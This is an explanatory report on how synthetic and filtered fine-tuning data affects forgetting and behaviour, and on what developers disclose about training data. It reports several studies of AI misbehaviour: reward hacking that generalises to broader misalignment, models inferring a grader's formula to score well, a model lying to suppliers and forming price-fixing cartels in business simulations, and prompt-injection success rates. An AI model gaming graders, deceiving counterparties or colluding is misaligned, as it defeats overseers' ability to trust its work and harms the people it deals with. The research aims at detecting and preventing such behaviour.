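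One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved between learning a new task and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics. On the science task, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

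Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the student's current responses and makes the wrong ones less likely. To separate these two differences, the group tested a version that trained only on the student's current correct responses, and it caused about as little forgetting as the full method. A method that used wrong responses as negative examples but took all its text from outside sources behaved like SFT. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than the negative examples.

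Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, added a comparison closer to ordinary dataset building. One set of SFT data came from Llama-3.3-70B. For another, they had the student answer each prompt five times before training and kept all the correct responses. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks other than the training task, including mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

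| Student and training task | SFT on Llama-3.3-70B's responses | SFT on the student's own filtered responses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
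| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Using the student's own responses reduced the loss in three cases and slightly or moderately increased it in the other three. A dataset that the student wrote once, before training, evidently does not always prevent forgetting. Sampling new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts worked much better. In two Qwen models, this matched or exceeded the target accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting.

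SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On a chat benchmark, the original Llama 8B model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4. After SFT on Llama-3.3-70B's responses, it won 23.5% when the training task was following instructions, 11.6% when it was general knowledge and none when it was arithmetic puzzles. After reinforcement learning, it won between 41.2% and 43.1%. The fall to zero probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than a loss of knowledge, and behavioural fine-tuning risks this kind of change.

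The size of these losses depends on the training settings. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but SFT then fell short of its best score on the target task, even with more passes through the data. Both studies trained models on skills with checkable answers, so neither measures how much models forget when trained for honesty or tone.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts. In a toy experiment, a small network that could recognise clothing was trained to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit. The divergence explained 96% of the variation across training methods in how much the network forgot about recognising clothing. In the language-model experiments, it explained 71% of the variation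 in forgetting.

The toy experiment also tested SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network's outputs, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Responses from another source can therefore be fairly safe if they are close to what the student would write.

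Later results make the rule look less general. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounts for only 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained Llama 1B on general knowledge, its own responses caused less divergence than the larger model's responses but more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model even though it had diverged more, apparently because SFT had rearranged more of the internal components behind that ability.

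The match between generator and student also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used responses from Qwen3-32B to train two students. Qwen3-14B forgot much less than Gemma-3-12B, and it outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside the training task. The Gemma student had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen student had not, so model family may not be the only reason for the difference.

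On-policy training does not prevent all forgetting either. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models lost the ability to solve some of their own training problems during reinforcement learning. In mathematics, these losses offset much of the continuing gain, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell.

Including examples of existing behaviour in the training data can help preserve it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model with one old and one new behaviour. SFT on only the new behaviour eventually reduces the old one's share to zero, but if a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, its share settles at λ.

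Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes another way to recover lost behaviour. The student model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a teacher model. According to Yiran's notes on the post, training Qwen3-8B on new material alone raised its score on questions about that material from 18% to 43%, but cut its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When new material made up 70% of the training data, the model scored 36% on the questions and 79% on instruction-following. Subsequent on-policy distillation raised these scores to 41% and 83%, so the model recovered most of its instruction-following without losing the new knowledge.

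### What the student's own responses cannot teach

On-policy training has the same limit as filtering. If the student never shows the target behaviour, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. When only one response in a thousand is accepted, full compliance requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the original model. In a simulation by Chen's group, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

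Even when the student can produce the behaviour, it may learn faster from better responses. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the larger model's responses improved instruction-following by 25.2 percentage points in Llama 8B and 24.2 in Qwen 7B, compared with 18.4 and 17.0 for reinforcement learning. But after SFT, Llama lost 27.8 points on other tasks and Qwen lost 5.6. A developer who wants a large change in one behaviour might accept Qwen's loss but probably not Llama's. Anthropic's instructed and rewritten responses also reduced misbehaviour far more than ordinary responses that had been filtered, though that comparison did not measure forgetting.

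A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better result, even in on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must offer something the student has not already learned.

### The student under temporary instructions

A developer can have the student answer with extra instructions and later delete them. The responses can then show behaviour the student would rarely produce unprompted, while keeping much of its usual style. As with a generator's hidden instruction, the distance from the student's unprompted responses is the average difference in the responses' log-probability with and without the deleted instructions. Here the developer can calculate it from the stored responses, because the deleted text is known and both probabilities come from the same model.

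In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between a model given an example of a good response and the same model without one. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct made the correct tool call in 42% of tasks without an example and in all of them with one. Copying could explain this, since the example contained the correct call, but the group read 50 of the model's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in every one. The model given the example was 0.68 nats from the model without it, while a model trained on the examples by SFT was 1.26 nats away.

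The group had the student answer without the example, then trained its token probabilities towards those of the copy that was given the example. It did not run SFT on the responses written with the example in view. Across the tasks tested, the method taught new skills and facts better than ordinary SFT and caused much less forgetting. The advantage came from combining a teacher close to the student with text the student wrote, so a stored dataset of instructed responses would not necessarily share it.

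*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested such a stored dataset. The model answered programming problems with extra information in its context, and the researchers ran SFT on its successful answers. This model solved fewer problems and forgot more than one trained on-policy with guidance from a copy of itself that was given the same kind of extra information.

Training the student on more of the informed copy's text can also do harm. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), adding the copy's reasoning to its answers helped with tool use but hurt mathematics and science. The reasoning often included redundant checks, formatting habits and incorrect intermediate claims, and the student's responses to mathematics problems became longer. This is a reason to check the reasoning in behavioural data separately from the final reply before keeping both.

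### Invented faults and the model's own

Some behavioural datasets include faults on purpose, for example to teach a model to admit its mistakes. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, compared invented mistakes with real ones. In each training conversation, the assistant gave a right or wrong answer to a factual question and then truthfully said whether it had lied. The wrong answers in one version were ones GPT-4.1 had given when asked the question ten times, and those in the other were ones it had not given in any of the ten attempts. The questions and wording were otherwise the same.

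They told the trained models to defend a wrong answer and conceal the error, then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The score was the rate of confessing to wrong answers minus the rate of falsely confessing to right ones. It was 48 points after training on invented mistakes and 5 after training on real ones, which was no better than the original model. Training on invented mistakes also worked much better than training on real ones in a test where the model acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address.

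Training on invented mistakes made the student much less accurate. On new questions that the original model had answered correctly, this student was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the student trained on real mistakes. The post gives the original model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, but the conclusion holds with either figure. The training had taught the model to state falsehoods as well as confess them, and the group reports that the method did not work without the wrong answers.

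They could not explain why training on invented mistakes produced broader honesty than training on the model's own. How strongly the model believed its own mistakes made little difference, although it hardly believes invented ones, by definition. The results come from one model and mostly one training run per condition, but they are a clear counterexample to the idea that data closer to the student is always better.

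Reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring method to get a high score instead of doing the task, provides a less controlled comparison. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, used SFT on 1,073 demonstrations that GPT-4o wrote and a model filtered. The trained models began to exploit the scoring method on new kinds of task, and some also became misaligned in unrelated ways.

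In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only*, Yudelson and Ivanov instead let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B discover exploits during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar conduct showed essentially no increase in misbehaviour, whereas SFT on demonstrations from an earlier study made both models broadly misaligned.

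Those demonstrations contained insecure code, a different fault from the exploits in the programming tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples' source. A cleaner test would use SFT to train some fresh copies of a model on transcripts of exploits it had found itself, and others on invented demonstrations of the same exploits.

Exploits that a model finds for itself can also have wider effects. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose as models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but not in runs where models never learned to hack. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some misalignment in open models, but not consistently. Invented demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to how much misalignment a naturally learned fault will cause, and could overstate or understate it.

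A model's own responses may be a better guide than responses from other sources to which exploits it will use. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that SFT on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, though a few kinds appeared only after training. When not asked to look for exploits, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS models used them in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for the Qwen models.

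Even a few faulty examples can matter if later training rewards the fault. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that student models learned reward hacking when it made up just 1% of the SFT examples from another model, and that later reinforcement learning amplified it. A judge that removes most faulty examples could easily leave 1% behind.

### Detectors trained on synthetic examples

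Activation detectors, or probes, provide separate evidence on whether generated examples resemble natural ones. A detector is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as it processes a conversation to predict a label, such as whether the situation is high-stakes. The simplest detector calculates w·h + b from a vector of activity h, and training adjusts only w and b. If a detector trained on generated conversations also works on real ones, the model must represent something relevant to the label similarly in both.

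The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues (2025, Actionable Interpretability workshop) trained detectors for high-stakes situations on synthetic data, and their average AUROC on varied real-world data was above 0.91.

How well generated examples train a detector depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained detectors for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. Detectors trained on the test distributions scored about 0.98 for all three. For instruction-following, a detector trained on 590 examples generated from a general description scored only 0.71, so the model's activations contained the necessary information but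 the generated examples did not teach the detector to find it.

Much of the difficulty was in covering different kinds of failure. An unjustified refusal and a misquoted document are both failures to follow instructions, but a detector trained on one may miss the other. The table shows the typical AUROC when Checkervarty took a detector trained on one kind of example and tested it on the other kinds in the same collection.

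| Concept | Generated examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Detectors transferred better between kinds of generated examples than between kinds of real examples. Generated examples of different faults apparently have more in common than natural ones do, so testing only on generated data would make a detector seem to generalise better than it does. The "real" collections also contained some constructed replies, so the difference from fully natural data could be larger.

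*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) identified directions in a model's activity associated with reward hacking in programming tasks. Steering the model away from them also reduced hacking on ordinary-language questions from Taylor's dataset. But the model's activity was distributed differently on those questions than on the programming tasks, so the researchers had to choose new thresholds for when to intervene.

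These results carry over to fine-tuning only in part. A detector learns what separates positive from negative examples, so it can ignore a stilted style that both share. SFT has no negative examples, so the student learns to reproduce the style too. Detector training also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot cause forgetting. If a detector works on natural examples, the generated data captures some of the intended concept, but this is little evidence that fine-tuning on the data would avoid side effects. Failure on natural examples is more useful as a warning, particularly if adding the missing kinds of example fixes the detector.

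One experiment connects activation evidence to the effects of training. In Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution*, OLMo 2 7B had begun complying with certain harmful requests after preference training. Goodfire used an activation-based detector to find the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model. This reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without a loss of general performance, a better result than removing examples chosen by a language-model judge.

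## What developers disclose and what a provenance record should contain

In May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 without some of the training it had given the previous version, Claude Opus 4.7. That training covered business skills and resistance to other AI agents that try to cheat or mislead the model. Anthropic had found that the training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty.

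Removing it had drawbacks, which appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email, negotiating prices and managing stock. Its score is its final bank balance.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

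Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, and says that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels but did so less often than they had. The two models differ in other ways too, so the missing training may not account for the whole loss. Its absence does not obviously explain, for example, why Opus 4.8 earned less at the higher effort setting.

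Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, suspects that removing the training also made the model less resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a file or web page to redirect an agent. When the models operated a computer through its graphical interface, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 7.1% of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7. In a web browser, Opus 4.8 did better, at 31.5% against 40.0%, but the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which favours Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not connect either result to the removed training, so the link is plausible but unproven.

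In explaining the removal, Anthropic does not say whether a model wrote the training data or a judge filtered it. The company refers to "training environments", a term developers often use for reinforcement-learning tasks, so there may have been no stored dataset of responses. The case is therefore not evidence that generated data caused the dishonesty. It does show that a developer may need to trace a fault in a finished model to one part of its training, which requires a record of what each part contained.

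Outsiders have no such record. In June 2026, deceptive negotiation returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Fable 5 received that training, the old training or neither. Andon Labs had seen similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders also can't tell whether those models shared any training with Opus 4.7.

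### System cards and technical reports

Developers usually describe a model's training data in its system card, the document they publish about its abilities and risks. Anthropic describes the data for Opus 4.8 as a proprietary mix of public internet content, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". In the same passage, it lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning and filtering methods, but does not identify the other models, give their share of the fine-tuning data, or mention a judge. The passage has more detail about Anthropic's web crawler, probably because of copyright disputes. The crawler follows websites' instructions on what it may collect and does not access password-protected pages.

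This wording changes little between releases. Mowshowitz summed up the passage as "Standard training disclosures. No changes." The training section of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card opens with the same description, and DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gave the corresponding section the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

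Anthropic discloses much more about the judges in its tests. To measure how closely Opus 4.8 follows Claude's constitution, the company had Opus 4.7 score about 1,000 transcripts on 15 dimensions, from −3 to +3. Anthropic names the judge, lists the dimensions and warns that the scores may reflect the judge's biases. A similar paragraph about the training data would answer several of the questions the card leaves open.

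Other large developers have been similarly brief. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) listed AI-generated synthetic data among its data sources. Neither description identified a generator or a judge.

Technical reports and research posts can be far more detailed. NVIDIA publishes much of its training data alongside its Nemotron reports. Kutasov and colleagues describe their pipeline step by step in their post, but readers still have to estimate how many of the honeypot transcripts the judge rejected.

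### What laws and documentation standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models newly placed on the EU market, including open ones. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can start enforcing these rules.

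Providers must use a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. In its section on synthetic data, providers state whether they used AI-generated data, what type of content it was, and which general-purpose models on the market produced it. They must also give information about other generators, including their own unreleased models.

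A completed template should therefore list the generators, but only for the model as a whole. A provider that used six could name all six without saying which one wrote the data on honesty. A judge that only selects examples does not generate data, so the provider need not name it. The template's part on data processing covers copyright and illegal content but has no entry for acceptance rates.

The summary also leaves out most fine-tuning by companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally counts as a provider only if its changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes a tiny fraction of that.

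Regulators can learn more than the public because the Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Complete documentation would describe the judge, though the Act does not specifically require acceptance rates.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California, if they released or substantially modified the system in or after 2022. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the law may cover companies that the European rules do not. It exempts some security, aviation and national defence systems.

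Developers covered by AB 2013 must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. In it, they must say whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation", and they may add what the synthetic data was for. They must also disclose any cleaning, processing or modification of the datasets and its purpose. A developer could probably comply by confirming that it used synthetic data and filtered it for quality.

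Documentation standards go further but are voluntary. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a list of questions for dataset creators. Several suit filtered data well, such as how the creators obtained the data, whether it is a sample from a larger set, how they chose the sample, and whether they kept the raw version. Thorough answers would reveal the generator, the judge and the overall acceptance rate. But the list predates the routine use of language models for this work and has no questions specific to them. Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry group MLCommons, has an optional field for annotation software, where a developer could name a judge.

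| Document | Status | Generator | Judge | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Mandatory | Yes, for the whole model | No | No |
| AB 2013 | Mandatory | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | No | No |
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Voluntary | With a full answer | With a full answer | Overall rate, with a full answer |

Information is sometimes missing from disclosures because it was never recorded. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* that none of the major software libraries for generating training data explicitly records which source passage each example came from. A developer who relies on such a library's defaults may be unable to reconstruct that link later, even if the law requires it.

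### Reasons for withholding detail

Competition is the most common reason for withholding information. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment section in the Opus 4.8 card, the company said it did not want to publish competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims it could not yet support. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing in part that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. The AI Act also makes allowance for trade secrets, stating that the public summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

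The argument is strongest for complete prompts and datasets, which a rival could copy. It is much weaker for details such as the use of one model as both generator and judge, or the judge's 15% acceptance rate for medical responses. Acceptance rates could embarrass a developer by showing which subjects its generator handles badly, but they would do little to help a rival build a better dataset.

A developer can also show the full record to a reviewer and publish only a summary and the reviewer's opinion. Anthropic did roughly this with its own model, Mythos Preview, which had access to many of the company's internal discussions. The resulting review described the draft as broadly accurate but recommended acknowledging more clearly that no test checked specifically for the model gaming its training. Anthropic published this opinion and agreed that better measurements would be desirable. An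 outside auditor with the same access would be more independent than the developer's own model.

Publishing a rubric could also make it easier to game, because the text may end up in the pretraining data of later models, which could learn to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. Anthropic found related behaviour when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8. About 0.1% of episodes contained speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In some of these, the model inferred the scoring formula from a baseline score and optimised for it.

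Keeping the training rubric secret gives only partial protection, since a model can guess at criteria it has never seen. It also prevents outsiders from noticing what the rubric leaves out. Publishing the rubric while keeping the evaluation prompts private would preserve much of the protection, because a model that had memorised the rubric would still face unfamiliar prompts. Developers could also publish a rubric once they have stopped using it.

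Cost is a weaker objection if record-keeping starts early. The names of the models, their instructions, the scores and the numbers of rejected examples already pass through the pipeline, so saving them takes little extra work. Reconstructing them a year later may be impossible if a model is no longer available or somebody has overwritten a prompt. Human review takes more time. At five minutes per example, reading 200 examples takes about 17 hours, and long records of agents at work take longer. Paying for that time still costs little compared with training a large model and then finding a fault in it.

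### The fields of a provenance record

A provenance record describes how a developer generated, filtered, edited and checked a dataset. Each field in the table below would help someone find a particular kind of failure.

| Field | What to record | Failure it would help detect |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Exact model and version, sampling settings, share of examples from each model | Traits or habits specific to one generator |
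| Full instructions | All prompts, including text deleted before training | Responses that make sense only alongside the deleted text |
| Human seed material | Source, date and a link from each example | Narrow coverage, invented facts, overlap with tests |
| Judge, rubric and threshold | Exact model, full criteria, cut-off, and what the judge could see | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Kinship | Shared families, starting weights or training data among generator, judge and student | Lenient judging and trait transfer |
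| Acceptance rate by category | Attempts, kept examples and reasons for rejection, by topic and difficulty | Loss of hard prompts |
| Edits | Who or what revised which examples, with copies from before and after | Habits added by the rewriter, traces left by deletions |
| Human checks | Number and selection of examples, reviewers' instructions, results | Mistakes that several judges share |
| Realism checks | Comparisons with real prompts and with the student's own responses | Behaviour tied to artificial prompts, damage to other abilities |
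| Held-out results | Scores before and after training, including on unrelated behaviour | Learning limited to the training format, side effects |

A provenance record should include the generator's exact version, because companies update models without changing their names and because two generators given the same instructions can affect a student differently, as Dixit found with agent data. The choice of generator can also affect results more than the filter does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a student to answer questions about contracts, medical abstracts and encyclopedia articles, and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. Without filtering, replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the score from 0.523 to 0.573. The best filter added 0.016 with the small generator and only 0.003 with the large one, which may be noise.

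If a record links each answer to its seed material, a judge can compare the answer with the passage the generator used. Bhattacharjee's group tested judges on about 3,500 dialogue responses already labelled for faithfulness to their sources. They measured F1, which combines how many bad responses a judge catches with how often its rejections are right. Their largest judge scored 0.614 with the exact passage and 0.590 with one found by searching afterwards. Their smallest judge did slightly better with the search result, so the link gave only a modest benefit. The rubric's coverage mattered far more. A judge that scored general quality without seeing any source reached only 0.184, because it rejected most of the faithful responses.

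A provenance record should report acceptance rates by topic, because each topic's share of the finished dataset depends on its acceptance rate. It should also report them by criterion. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, the source check alone rejected 8.5% of examples, the quality check alone rejected 36.6%, and both checks rejected another 17.8%. A reader given only the overall acceptance rate of 37% could not tell that most of the rejections came from the quality check.

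A record should give the pass rate before and after repair, because a high final rate can mean either that the generator did well or that another model revised much of its output. In another test with that generator, Bhattacharjee's group diagnosed each rejected example and used the diagnosis to repair it, and 88.5% of examples eventually passed. When the group instead generated new responses to the same prompts, 72.2% passed. These figures and the reported recovery rates imply that about 58% had passed at the first attempt.

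A developer can measure a judge's accuracy by planting known faults. Bhattacharjee's group planted faults in about a fifth of their examples. For the two larger generators, the checks caught 82–90% of answers that contradicted their source or came from the wrong subject area. They caught only 24–42% of the faults in instruction quality. The overall acceptance rate would not have revealed this weakness. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so human review is still needed alongside this kind of test.

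To document realism, a record can state how accurately a capable model distinguishes the training examples from real ones. In tests described by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 separated real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. If half the examples were real, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.58 between the two distributions. Anthropic found that its audit transcripts were harder to tell from real ones when they continued actual coding sessions. Both tests used evaluation data, but a developer could run the same comparison on training prompts before using them.

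Held-out results are most informative when the developer trains otherwise identical models with and without the dataset. The record should also name the released models trained on it. If one of them later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can check which datasets it shares with other dishonest models. Without this list, the developer has to start by searching the model's entire training.

### The record for the subagent-authorization dataset

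*From Procedures to Permissions* discloses much more than usual about its dataset, which teaches an agent to limit the access it gives its subagents, so it is a good example for filling in these fields. The generator started from Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. For each Skill, it generated a task, the input files and a step-by-step procedure, then carried out the task with the procedure in view.

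| Field | Published | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | GLM-5.2 for tasks, procedures and trajectories | Sampling settings |
| Full instructions | Prompt templates for all three stages | Full text of the system prompt kept in the training examples |
| Human seed material | Files from Agent Skills | Which collection, how many Skills, overlap with the tests |
| Judge, rubric and threshold | GLM-5.2 in a separate session; four pass-or-fail criteria, all required | Error rate against human verdicts |
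| Kinship | Same model as generator and judge; students from the Qwen3.5 family | Whether either family trained on the other's outputs |
| Acceptance rate | 2,871 of 4,413 (65%), with counts by reason for rejection | Rate by subject, by Skill, or for tasks with protected files |
| Edits | Deletion of the procedure; shortening of overlong examples | How many examples were shortened; any removal of near-duplicates |
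| Human checks | None | Whether anyone read a sample systematically |
| Realism checks | The judge looked for unnatural behaviour | Any comparison with real users' tasks |
| Held-out results | Three benchmarks of agents' work | Effects on honesty, safety or ordinary conversation |

After training, the larger student completed 56.6% of tasks on ClawArena-Team, a held-out benchmark for managing subagents, up from 45.0%. Its precision rose from 59.9% to 73.3% in granting tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% in granting file access.

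The creators also trained a student on randomly selected trajectories instead of those the judge had accepted, a kind of control that Anthropic's first honeypot experiment lacked. The student's file precision was 30.5%, lower than before training. For this dataset, whether training helped or harmed the target behaviour depended on the filter.

That result is puzzling because none of the four criteria in the published rubric covers whether the main agent granted more access than necessary. The criteria are a correct result, respect for protected files, natural behaviour and real use of the Skill, so an agent could give a subagent the whole workspace and still pass. The narrow grants presumably came from the procedure, which listed the minimum files and tools for each delegated step, but file precision was still 38.3% when the generator did not see the procedure, well above the result without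 the judge. Trajectories with wrong results or shortcuts may also have contained looser grants, in which case rejecting those trajectories would have removed many of the loose grants indirectly. Comparing the grants in accepted and rejected trajectories would test this explanation.

The protected-files criterion also tested fewer trajectories than the overall counts suggest. The generator's instructions called for 40–50% of tasks to have no protected files, and those tasks passed automatically. The 129 violations make up 3% of all trajectories but, if the generator followed its instructions, 5–6% of those in which a violation was possible.

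*From Procedures to Permissions* charts the subjects of its accepted examples, most of which are about software engineering, data analytics, or security and compliance. It concludes that filtering did not concentrate the data in a single area. But without a matching chart for the rejected examples, readers cannot tell how the filter changed the mix.

Their examples of rejected trajectories suggest that filtering probably reduced the share of tasks that need live accounts. An agent asked to schedule social-media posts failed because the service refused its login. Another could not run a news crawler because it had no browser with a logged-in account, so it used an old results file instead. The judge was right to reject both, but if most tasks that needed live accounts failed this way, the dataset would contain few of them, and the student would see few of the situations where careful control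 of access matters most. Acceptance rates for each Skill would show whether this happened.

The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, agreed with GLM-5.2 on 91 of 100 sampled trajectories. If each judge accepted about 65% at random, they would agree about 55% of the time, so this is much better than chance. Allowing for sampling error, the agreement rate across the full set is probably between 84% and 95%.

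Two judges can agree and both be wrong. In each of the nine disagreements, one judge must have been wrong, so the two made at least nine errors between them. The comparison does not show whether they made more, or how many, because both could have been wrong about any of the other 91. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes wrong even when unanimous. The two judges here used the same rubric, which had no criterion for excessive access.

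A person could use this comparison to estimate accuracy by rereading the same 100 trajectories and judging them against the dataset's purpose instead of the rubric. GLM-5.2 probably accepted about 65 of them. If six of those granted far more access than the task required, the full dataset would contain roughly 265 such examples, each teaching the student the habit that the dataset was meant to remove.
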